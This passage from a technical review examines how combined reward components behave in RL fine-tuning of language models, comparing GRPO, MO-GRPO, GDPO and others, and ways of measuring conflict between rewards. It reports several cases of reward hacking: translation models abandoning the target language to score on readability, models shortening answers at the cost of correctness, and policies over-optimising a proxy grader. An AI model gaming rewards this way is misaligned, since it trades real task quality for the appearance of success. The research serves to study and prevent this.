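| Japanese, Qwen | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.65 → 0.60 | 0.67 → 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 0.73 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 3.20 | 53.9% |
| Chinese, Llama | 0.69 → 0.62 | 2.44 → 2.98 | 33.2% |

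Readability rose and accuracy fell in all five runs. The judge still preferred three of the trained models to their base models, so losing some accuracy did not always make the translations worse overall.

The Llama models did much worse because they raised readability by often writing in the wrong language. The one trained on Japanese first avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, it produced a simpler English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A Japanese translation by a model trained with a different method scored 0.40 and 0.69. The English sentence has the higher total, 1.56 compared with 1.09, so GRPO was raising the combined reward as intended. In the Chinese runs, the share of Llama's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

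The variances fit the explanation. In the Japanese training run that Ichihara and colleagues plotted, readability always had a larger standard deviation than accuracy. Across four kinds of test text, Llama's readability scores had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.23, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for accuracy. If the ratio of standard deviations was similar within training groups, a correlation between the two rewards below about −0.3 or −0.4 would have been enough to lower accuracy.

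When the researchers repeated the Japanese experiment with the larger Qwen2.5-7B, however, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 without lowering accuracy, which stayed at 0.68. A reward with a larger variance has more influence, but the other reward falls only if the two conflict strongly enough.

The same pattern appears outside language. *ProMORNA* (2026) describes a model that designs mRNA sequences and learns from a weighted sum of five metrics. Under ordinary GRPO, predicted stability and predicted translation efficiency dominated the sum early in training. Both improved, while all the other metrics deteriorated.

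### Normalising each component separately

MO-GRPO, the remedy that Ichihara and colleagues propose, normalises each component before adding them:

advantage = (R₁ − mean of R₁) / σ₁ + (R₂ − mean of R₂) / σ₂.

Each component now has a standard deviation of 1 within the group. With two components, each has a correlation of √((1 + ρ)/2) with the advantage, where ρ is the correlation between the components. The correlations with the advantage change from 0.20 and 0.98 to 0.71 each in the case with standard deviations of 1 and 5, and from 0 and 0.87 to 0.50 each in the case where ρ is −0.5. Neither component can have a negative correlation with the advantage, however strongly the two conflict. *GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward separately before adding them.

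MO-GRPO did better than both GRPO and Dr. GRPO in every translation run:

| Language and model | Accuracy, MO-GRPO | Readability, MO-GRPO | Win rate, GRPO | Win rate, Dr. GRPO | Win rate, MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.69 | 0.76 | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 0.67 | 0.67 | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.66 | 0.69 | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
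| Chinese, Qwen | 0.73 | 2.85 | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 0.71 | 2.55 | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Accuracy never fell below the base model's, and only 5.6% of Llama's Chinese translations were in another language. The win rates are harder to interpret, and no people rated the translations. Qwen's Japanese translations scored almost the same as the base model's on both metrics, yet the judge preferred them 88.8% of the time, so it must have responded to something that the two averages don't measure.

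Two further tests suggest that normalising within each group isn't essential. In the first, the researchers added a large penalty for text that wasn't in Chinese. GRPO's win rate with Llama rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% that MO-GRPO reached with the same penalty. In the second, they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance and kept them fixed. This also prevented reward hacking, but the results were slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. The researchers conclude that the rewards mainly need a reasonable scale, although a fixed scale may not suit new kinds of text.

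A simpler experiment shows how separate normalisation can help even when the rewards agree. A policy chose among 50 options, each with a fixed value, and three rewards reported that value with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first. On average all three rank the options identically, so only their noise conflicts. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO found a better policy faster. When all the options are equally likely, the spread in their values is about 0.3 times the noise in the plain sum and about 2.3 times the noise in the normalised sum. The experiment favours MO-GRPO because the largest variance was almost all noise. If that variance had carried useful information, normalising would have reduced the influence of the most informative reward.

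### The costs of equal influence

The developer may not want both components to have equal influence. Separate normalisation cancels any weight applied to a component beforehand, because the weight multiplies both the component and its standard deviation. In the running example, MO-GRPO acts like a penalty of λ = 0.49 on the base model's answers, whether the developer set λ to 0.1 or 10. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when one objective matters more, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable. They suggest applying weights after normalising but leave this to future work.

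When two components conflict strongly, giving them equal influence can also mean that the model trains very little on either. In the running example, both correlations would be only 0.11, and the advantages would have a standard deviation of 0.21 instead of 1. Ichihara and colleagues found something similar when they combined a learned preference score with a reward for staying close to a reference length. With Qwen, GRPO raised the preference score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to the base model on both. They consider this the best outcome when the objectives conflict, but a developer who wanted better answers would have gained little from the training.

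A nearly constant component can also gain too much influence. Suppose four answers have 200, 201, 202 and 203 tokens. After normalisation, their length rewards run from 1.34 to −1.34, the same as for answers of 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens. The code published with MO-GRPO adds 0.0001 to each standard deviation, which prevents division by zero but has little effect on a component whose standard deviation is 0.01. If the small differences are noise, the update amplifies them. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for ordinary GRPO, where the minimum noise in the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward.

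*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, shows how damaging this amplification can be. It studies agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned 10 points for success and a much smaller reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the small reward could supply most of the remaining variation, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnified it to full scale. Runs with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all ended with success rates of 1% or less. Removing only that division restored success to the level reached without the prediction reward. Ordinary GRPO amplifies a small component like this when the other rewards barely vary, whereas MO-GRPO rescales every component in every group.

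A related problem arises when one objective is already close to its maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which small differences in a nearly perfect format reward lead GDPO to rank a less correct answer above a more correct one.

The guarantee against pushing a component down also fails with three or more components. Suppose one component has a correlation of −0.6 with each of two others, which are uncorrelated with each other. After separate normalisation, its correlation with the advantage is −0.26, because the other two outweigh it. Ichihara and colleagues tested three rewards only in the artificial choice among 50 options.

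An independent comparison found no benefit from separate normalisation when one of the rewards concerned length. Jiang, Song and colleagues (*DVAO*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on maths with equal weights on accuracy and staying within a length limit. Adding the rewards before normalising gave 39.0% accuracy, with 96.4% of answers within the limit. Normalising them separately gave 38.8% and 96.2%. GDPO, which normalises them separately and then rescales the result over the whole batch, kept 97.8% of answers within the limit but reached only 13.4% accuracy. The low accuracy may be specific to this setup, since GDPO slightly outperformed GRPO on average when Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write code.

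DVAO, Jiang and colleagues' method, did best, with 42.2% accuracy and 99.9% of answers within the limit. It normalises each component but weights it by its standard deviation, which undoes the normalisation. Within a group, its advantage is the same centred weighted sum as in ordinary GRPO, divided by a different number. Each component's correlation with the advantage is therefore unchanged, so the better results can't come from equalising the components' influence within a group. CorrGRPO also changes only the divisor, and outperformed both GRPO and GDPO in the coding experiments. Both methods change how strongly each prompt contributes to training, which may matter as much as the balance between components.

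### Accuracy rewards and answers that are too short

Answers can also get shorter when no component of the reward favors brevity. Shapira and colleagues show that any property of an answer shifts according to its covariance with the reward. If the base model's shorter answers are more often right, a reward for accuracy alone will shorten its answers. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a strong link between brevity and accuracy across models. It also notes that reinforcement learning often shortens answers while correctness holds steady or improves, so a drop in length alone is not evidence of reward hacking.

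In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, however, answers often became less correct as they got shorter. Its main experiments trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about 21,000 questions, most of them about images. A rule-based check scored answers to the three-quarters of questions with verifiable answers, and a learned reward model scored the rest. The paper notes that the reward model tended to favour verbose explanations, but the answers still got shorter.

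The paper's penalty on short wrong answers stabilised their length but left average accuracy across the five benchmarks at 43.1. Scores rose on MathVerse (from 41.9 to 44.5) and MathVista (from 67.4 to 68.0) and fell on the other three. Brevity may therefore have caused fewer of the errors than it seemed to when the answers were shrinking.

The training data can determine whether answers grow or shrink. In *LMM-R1* (2025), another study of small multimodal models, answers shrank from about 150 tokens to fewer than 80 over 120 steps of training on questions with images. Training on text alone lengthened answers from 600 to more than 800 tokens within 40 steps.

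Text-only training can also make answers too short when the model mainly optimises an easier reward. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) describes a half-billion-parameter model trained on several rewards, including one for correctness and one for giving an integer answer. Under one reward scheme, its answers became shorter as it optimised the integer reward, while its correctness reward stayed low.

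## How is conflict between rewards measured?

Developers can measure conflict between two rewards by correlating them over a set of answers. A change in answer length doesn't by itself show that they conflict. Developers also need to distinguish a conflict between two components from a conflict between a component and the true reward. In the invented example, the preference score and brevity (the token count with its sign reversed) have a correlation of −0.98 over the base model's answers, so they conflict almost completely. The preference score and the true reward have a correlation of 0.59, so some training on the score should help. Only the second correlation requires an outside judge of quality.

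### Correlation within a prompt and across prompts

The simplest measure is the correlation between the two rewards across several answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, use it to compare an inexpensive reward model, the proxy, with an expert judge. They justify it with the covariance condition, treating the expert reward as the property that training on the proxy changes. They found that a clean estimate requires on the order of a thousand scored answers.

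Pooling the answers to all prompts into a single correlation can give the opposite sign. Here is an invented case with three answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Tokens | Preference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 50, 100, 150 | 3.0, 3.5, 4.0 |
| Hard question | 400, 450, 500 | 0.0, 0.5, 1.0 |

Within each prompt, the score rises steadily with length, so the correlation between score and brevity is −1. Over all six answers it is +0.88, because the hard question gets long answers with low scores. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the relevant one.

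The pooled correlation is also arbitrary for a preference score. Adding 4 points to all three scores on the hard question doesn't change training, but it moves the pooled correlation from +0.88 to −0.90. Ye and Benton likewise warn that pooled correlations may be biased if a reward model systematically scores some groups higher.

Averaging within-prompt correlations can hide conflict. If the two rewards correlate at 0.8 on half of the prompts and −0.8 on the other half, the average is zero. Correlation also ignores scale, so it can't show which reward will dominate when the two are added.

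### Conflict in single answers and pairs

A finer measure looks at one answer at a time. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, normalise each component within the group of answers and then compare an answer's advantages. Their strict test marks an answer as conflicting if any two of its advantages have opposite signs. Their softer test uses the ratio

|sum of the weighted advantages| / sum of their absolute values.

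The ratio is 1 when all the components push the answer in the same direction and 0 when they cancel out. The results below, calculated before rounding, are for a group that contains each of the four invented answers once, with equal weights.

| Answer | Score advantage | Brevity advantage | Sum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, concise and right | −0.69 | 0.59 | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| B, long and thorough | 0.63 | −0.29 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
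| C, padded | 1.28 | −1.47 | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| D, short and wrong | −1.22 | 1.18 | −0.04 | 0.02 |

All four answers fail the strict test. D's sum is almost zero, as it would be for an answer with average results on both components. The advantages and the ratio show that D is extreme on both, in opposite directions.

The strict test finds more conflict as the number of components grows, even if the components are unrelated. When two independent components are each equally likely to be positive or negative, half of the answers get opposite signs by chance. With five such components, only one answer in 16 gets the same sign from all of them. A large share of conflicting answers is therefore evidence of conflict only if it exceeds the share expected by chance.

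In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two labels on 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The quality label went to the summary people chose, and the conciseness label went to the shorter one. The two labels named different winners in 60% of pairs. Judges who picked at random would disagree with the conciseness label about half the time, so 60% doesn't by itself indicate severe conflict. It means that people chose the longer summary somewhat more often than not, much as they did in the preference datasets that Singhal and colleagues examined. The figure doesn't measure how much better or longer the chosen summaries were.

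Labels can also come from reward models, which Xu, Tong and colleagues use in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* to test each sample for conflict before training. They prove that a sample mitigates conflict if and only if it meets their criterion. In practice, the test has the same errors as the reward models, so it can't detect a fault the models all share.

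### Change from the base model

Once training has started, developers can compare each component's average with its level in the base model. In the invented example, a penalty of λ = 1 shortens answers by 109 tokens but lowers the preference score by 0.53, so the two components clearly conflict. The comparison misses the conflict at λ = 0.5, where answers shorten by 2 tokens and the score rises by 0.03. With no penalty, the score would have risen by 0.78, so the penalty reduced the gain by 0.75. Only a comparison with a run trained on the score alone would reveal this reduction.

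*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to the true reward, measuring the harm from an imperfect reward as the gap between a model optimally trained on the true reward and one optimally trained on the proxy. In the example at β = 0.5, the optimal policy for the true reward earns 1.04, and the optimal policy for the preference score earns 0.85. Training on the score therefore improves on the base model's 0.71, but errors in the score leave the 0.19 gap. Real experiments use a stronger reward model or a large language model in place of the true reward.

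Chen, Li and colleagues tracked a different quantity for each component. Every 100 steps, they calculated how strongly the model preferred the winner to the loser in 2,000 held-out pairs:

margin = average of logistic(log-probability of winner − log-probability of loser),

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). With unequal weights, two existing methods generally improved the favoured component at the other's expense. Their own method, RACO, improved both margins.

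When the labels name different winners, the winner for quality is the loser for conciseness, so the two margins for that pair always add up to 1. Both averages can therefore rise only if the model improves on pairs where the labels agree. If those make up 40% of the held-out pairs, as in the full dataset, the two averages can't add up to more than 1.4. RACO did improve both margins, but that doesn't mean it resolved the conflict in the other 60%. The margins are also measured on summaries the trained model didn't write, so they don't show whether its own summaries got better or shorter.

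### The angle between gradients

A component's gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises the component fastest. The cosine of the angle between two gradients g₁ and g₂ is

cosine = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| × |g₂|).

The cosine between two rewards' gradients is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If the invented policy has one adjustable number per answer, its logit, each entry of the gradient is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. At the base model, the cosine between the gradients of score and brevity is −0.98, which matches the correlation between score and brevity to two decimal places because three of the four answers are equally likely. In a real network, different answers also share parameters, so making one long answer more likely can make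 others more likely too. Unlike the correlation, the cosine captures these side effects.

A single step can improve both components even when the cosine between their gradients is negative. Chen, Li and colleagues define a Pareto-critical point as one where no direction improves every component at once, to a first approximation. With two components whose gradients aren't zero, this requires a cosine of exactly −1. At −0.98, a step halfway between the two gradients still improves both components, but each at only about a tenth of the rate it would along its own gradient.

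This definition also makes the cosine hard to interpret late in training. As a policy approaches the Pareto frontier, the cosine approaches −1 even for reward components that mostly agree, provided each could still be increased by lowering the other. A strongly negative value at that stage may only mean that training has already made the improvements that help both.

Noise makes conflict look weaker than it is. Developers estimate gradients from small batches, and Chen, Li and colleagues point out that the very large number of parameters makes the directions noisy. Suppose each objective's gradient comes from its own batch and contains unrelated noise three times as long as the true gradient. Severe conflict, with a true cosine of −0.98 between the two gradients, would then appear as a cosine of about −0.10.

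Ye and Benton used gradients to predict how training on the proxy would change the expert reward. At each step, they recalculated the gradient using expert rewards instead of proxy rewards and projected it onto the model's actual update. The predictions were generally too high, and most were positive even while the expert reward was falling. Around step 560 of one run, the method predicted a decrease, but a much smaller one than they observed. They suggest that incoherent, hallucinated or very long answers can cause sudden collapses, which an estimate based on small steps would miss.

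### Frontiers and hypervolume

A single training run shows one compromise between the two rewards. The Pareto frontier can be estimated by training several policies with different reward weights, and hypervolume summarizes that frontier as one number. With two rewards, hypervolume is the area covered by rectangles that stretch from a chosen reference point to each policy's pair of scores, counting overlaps once.

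This example uses the optima at λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, with length measured in hundreds of tokens. The reference point has a score of zero and a length of 400 tokens.

- At λ = 0, the score is 2.11 and answers are 31 tokens shorter than the reference, so the rectangle's area is 2.11 × 0.31 = 0.65.
- At λ = 0.5, the score is 1.36 and answers are 202 tokens shorter, so the area is 1.36 × 2.02 = 2.75.
- The overlap is 1.36 × 0.31 = 0.42.

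The hypervolume is 0.65 + 2.75 − 0.42 = 2.98.

Adding the λ = 1 policy raises the hypervolume to 3.84, although that policy mostly gives the short wrong answer. The policy adds hypervolume because its short outputs extend the frontier and its score of 0.80 is above the reference score of zero. If the reference score were 1.0, the policy would add nothing. Choosing a reference point therefore means judging the lowest acceptable quality, and different choices can change which method ranks highest.

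Two methods can be compared without a single summary number when one's frontier lies entirely outside the other's. Chen, Li and colleagues trained policies at five weights on quality, from 0.2 to 0.8, and RACO's frontier of quality and conciseness margins was the outermost for both models they tested. In other comparisons they also plotted the model before training, which lets readers see whether a method improved both objectives or improved one while worsening the other.

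A frontier between two reward components can't show whether either one has diverged from the true reward. ODIN compared runs at matched lengths and avoided part of this problem by measuring quality with an outside judge instead of the score used in training.

### Win rates at equal length

An outside judge may itself favour long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed a correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Their correction estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It starts with a regression on the judge's choices:

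probability of a win = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d / s) + ψ × γ).

The first term, θ, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, d is the model's length minus the baseline's for that instruction, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the model's chances. The function tanh flattens out, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

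Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction using all the models together. They then fit the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change earlier results. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, keep the judge, baseline and instructions fixed, and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions.

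Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, the last term is zero and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The predicted win rate is then 59%. Without the length term it is 40%, so the model's lead in this example comes entirely from length.

In tests, the correction made it much harder to gain by writing more. Dubois and colleagues prompted six models to be concise or detailed:

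| Model | Raw win rate: concise, normal, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, normal, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9%, 50.0%, 64.3% | 41.9%, 50.0%, 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, 15.7%, 24.4% | 18.2%, 25.3%, 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, 18.3%, 24.6% | 23.0%, 23.7%, 23.2% |

The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is less certain because it is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07.

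The length-controlled win rate remained somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a model trained to follow length instructions had a rate between 23% and 29%, depending on the length requested. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from every model to learn the effect of length. AlpacaEval doesn't check that it has them, which may lead to bad estimates.

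This is especially a problem for models trained with a length penalty, whose answers may nearly all be short. If those answers lose because they leave out something important, the regression can attribute the losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction estimated 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the estimate to 12.2%, more than three times the raw rate. A developer who wants to know whether a penalty has damaged answers therefore also needs the raw win rate and a test of accuracy.

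### Agreement with an expert during training

A reward model's scores can match human judgements closely before policy training and poorly afterwards, because training changes the answers it scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a distribution shift, in which accuracy on the original answers doesn't guarantee accuracy on the optimised policy's answers.

In the invented example, the preference score and the true reward correlate at 0.59 over the base model's answers, but at −0.30 over the answers of the optimal policy at λ = 0. The correlation turns negative because that policy mostly chooses between the thorough answer B and the padded answer C, which the score ranks in the wrong order. Further optimisation, by lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25, then cuts the true reward from 0.85 to 0.70. The correlation between score and brevity changes only from −0.98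 to −0.95, so a developer who tracked only these two components would miss the change.

Ye and Benton measured agreement throughout training in two settings. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The proxy was a copy of the smaller model, prompted or fine-tuned to grade. Training on the expert's scores raised the expert reward by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. Training on the untuned proxy achieved only 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans before the expert reward began to fall, within a few hundred steps.

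The within-prompt correlation between proxy and expert declined during training, and tended to do so faster for proxies that the policy exploited more easily. Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's full written evaluations made it much more robust than fine-tuning it on the numerical scores alone. With the scores alone, each update restored agreement on the current answers, but the policy was over-optimising again within 200 steps.

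A proxy's initial agreement with the expert only partly predicted later results. Among proxies built by the same procedure, those with higher initial agreement usually led to better results. But proxies prompted with graded examples sometimes agreed closely with the expert and still failed sooner than proxies given a written rubric. In some later rounds, the expert reward fell while its correlation with the proxy reward was still positive.

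In a further experiment, Ye and Benton took fine-tuned proxies from successive rounds and used each one to train Qwen3-8B from scratch. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on answers close to the base model's. After several hundred steps, the proxies from later rounds agreed with the expert better, and the two later proxies they tested recovered the full gain while the first didn't. A test on the base model's answers alone could not have distinguished these proxies. Attempts to certify a length correction on a fixed set of answers have the same limitation.

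A decline in correlation may not be entirely due to the proxy. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If that noise is 4.5 points and the real quality of answers to one prompt has a standard deviation of 9, even a perfect proxy could correlate with the expert at no more than 0.89. If training halved the variation in real quality by making the answers more alike, that maximum would drop to 0.71. The falling expert reward is therefore stronger evidence of reward hacking, but it comes from one or two runs per method, and the expert was a language model whose preferences may be simpler than a person's.

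### The reward model against the base model

Expert judgements are expensive, so some researchers look for conflicts that might show where those judgements would be most useful. The base model assigns each answer a probability, and a reward model may rank the same answers quite differently. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) treat strong disagreement between the two models as a sign that neither has enough information about the prompt.

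The paper's Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score (PACS) measures how strongly the reward model and the base model disagree about a single answer. A second measure, based on Kendall's tau, compares how the two models rank all the sampled answers to a prompt. Kendall's tau counts the pairs of answers that two rankings put in the same order and subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders. The paper calls this measure a distance, but higher values mean closer agreement.

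In the invented example, the padded answer C has the highest preference score and the lowest base probability, so the two rankings disagree about C against every other answer. This disagreement correctly identifies the answer that the reward model overrates. With a real model, length can produce the same pattern without any error, because each token lowers the log-probability of the whole answer. At an average of −1 per token, an answer of 150 tokens has a log-probability of −150 and one of 500 tokens has −500. One answer of about 90 words in the paper has a log-probability of −288. A reward model that favours longer answers will therefore seem to conflict with the base model even when the longer answers are better.

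Liu, Khajavi and colleagues tested the measures with a 6.9-billion-parameter base model and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. For the safety task, they trained the two on mostly different categories of harm, so that each had gaps in its knowledge. They sampled eight answers per prompt and sent the prompts with the most conflict to a stronger judge. They then retrained the reward model on the judgements and trained the policy with PPO. A control used the same number of randomly chosen answers. The table gives the results with a stronger reward model as the judge, for the lowest and highest PACS thresholds in each task.

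| Task and threshold | Original reward model | Random answers | High-conflict answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, 1.4 (lower is better) | 3.92 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Harmfulness, 1.6 (lower is better) | 3.92 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness, 1.0 (higher is better) | −2.32 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness, 1.5 (higher is better) | −2.32 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

High-conflict answers gave better results than random ones in all four comparisons, which is good evidence that the measures help select useful answers. The improvement from lower to higher thresholds is weaker evidence. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues attribute it to more extreme conflicts, but the random control also improved, even though it had fewer answers at higher thresholds. Something other than conflict must therefore explain part of the improvement.

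PACS was less useful for measuring the finished model. On the safety task, the average PACS between the trained model and the stronger judge rose from 0.0003 at the lowest threshold to 0.16 at the highest, while the model became much safer. The researchers suggest that the conflicts left in a safer model are subtle and matter less. On helpfulness, PACS instead fell as the model improved, so a developer can't tell from the direction of change alone whether training helped.

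Ye and Benton tried a related method, requesting feedback on the answers where the proxy's and the expert's advantages differed most. The proxy agreed with the expert no better than when answers were chosen at random. They chose from about 100 answers to write prompts that could use only 5 to 10, whereas Liu, Khajavi and colleagues retrained the reward model's parameters on the selected answers. Disagreement may be more useful when the reward model can learn from many examples of it.

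## Do weights, conditions and limits set priorities as intended?

When two rewards conflict, a developer has to decide which matters more and build that into training. The simplest way is to give the less important reward a smaller weight. A condition is stricter, because an answer earns the less important reward only if it does well enough on the other. The developer can also set a limit, such as an average of 2,000 tokens per answer, and train the model to do as well as it can within that limit.

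*GDPO*, by researchers at NVIDIA, compares weights with conditions. Its maths experiments reward the model for correct final answers and for staying within a length limit. A program can check both, so the model can't raise its reward by exploiting errors in a learned preference score. The results show how well a developer can state a priority when the main reward is reliable.

### Equal advantages for unequal totals

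Suppose an answer earns one point for being correct and one for being short enough, and GRPO compares two answers to each prompt. On one prompt the totals are 0 and 1, and on another they are 0 and 2. GRPO normalises both pairs to advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, so the update reinforces the answer that met both goals no more strongly than the answer that met only one.

GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them. Totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71, because only one reward varies, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41. Rescaling over the whole batch then preserves the difference between the two cases.

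GDPO still loses some differences between answers. In one of the paper's examples, three answers each have a total reward of 1. Two are correct but too long, and one is short but wrong. The paper claims that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. This is true for each reward separately, since the correctness advantages are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the length advantages are −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. With equal weights, however, the two cancel for every answer, so GDPO learns nothing from this group either.

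Normalising each reward separately also gives more credit for rarer successes. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct and eight are short enough, the correct one gets an advantage of 3.75 for correctness, while each short one gets 0.97 for length. GDPO applies the developer's weights after this step, so normalising doesn't cancel them, whereas in MO-GRPO it does.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, would also distinguish totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. The researchers tried this when training Qwen2.5-1.5B to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO averaged 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format. Without the division, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never produced the correct format. GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%.

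### Lowering the weight on length

For the maths experiments, the researchers trained three models on about 40,000 competition-level problems. An answer earned one point if it was correct and another if it stayed within 4,000 tokens. The researchers cut answers off at 8,000 tokens during training but allowed up to 32,000 in the tests.

The smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, quickly learned to give short answers. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered more under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The longest answers in each GRPO batch also grew sharply, even though the average length reward stayed close to its maximum.

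With the larger DeepSeek-R1-7B, the researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Lowering it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points under either algorithm. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. The researchers conclude that a model often maximises the easier reward unless the weights differ enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

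A calculation shows why the weight has to fall so far. If long answers to a problem are correct 55% of the time but always exceed the limit, they earn 0.55 points on average. Short answers that always stay within the limit earn their accuracy plus the weight on length, so at a weight of 0.5 they need to be correct only 5% of the time to earn as much. The table shows this break-even accuracy for each weight, with and without the condition that only correct answers can earn the length reward.

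| Weight on length | Accuracy a short answer needs, plain sum | Accuracy it needs, with the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 44% |

With a plain sum, the three larger weights all favour shorter outputs despite almost any loss of accuracy. This calculation ignores normalisation but matches the pattern in the experiment.

### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

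The conditioned length reward is 1 if an answer is both correct and within the limit, and 0 otherwise, so a short wrong answer now gets no length reward. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, they all score the same and the update doesn't favour the shorter ones.

This condition largely prevented the early drop in correctness for DeepSeek-R1-7B. These are its results on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
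|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with the condition | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with the condition | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition changed the priority in the intended direction. With it, accuracy was higher under both algorithms, and more answers went over the limit. Compared with before training, GDPO with the condition made the model more accurate and reduced the share of overlong answers from 85.6% to 12.3%.

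The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 4.6 points the condition added under GDPO amount to between one and two problems. On the four other maths benchmarks, the condition changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Under GRPO, it lowered accuracy on three of them and left the fourth unchanged. The condition alone therefore does not reliably raise accuracy.

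The weight on length had a more predictable effect once the condition was in place. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers under both algorithms and on both plotted benchmarks. This fits the calculation above, in which the break-even accuracy rises gradually with the condition.

A condition stops a wrong answer from earning points for brevity, but a model can still gain by accepting a higher risk of being wrong. At a weight of 1, a short answer that is correct 40% of the time earns 0.8 points on average, while a long answer that is correct 55% of the time earns 0.55. To prevent this, the developer also needs a small weight. The paper's claim that a condition forces the model to maximise the more important reward first is therefore too strong.

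A reward without a condition can still work against correctness. One coding experiment combined a reward for passing tests with a length reward that only fully correct programs could earn. It then added a third reward for programs that ran without errors, whether or not their output was right. With GDPO, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5% on the CodeContests benchmark, but the pass rate fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points on all four benchmarks.

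Multiplying the rewards is another way to make one depend on the other. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in a video. The model learned to list many emotion words, because extra guesses raised the chance of a match and synonyms were not penalized. They fixed this by multiplying the accuracy reward by a factor that shrinks as the list grows longer than the correct one, so a short list with no correct emotions still gets zero reward.

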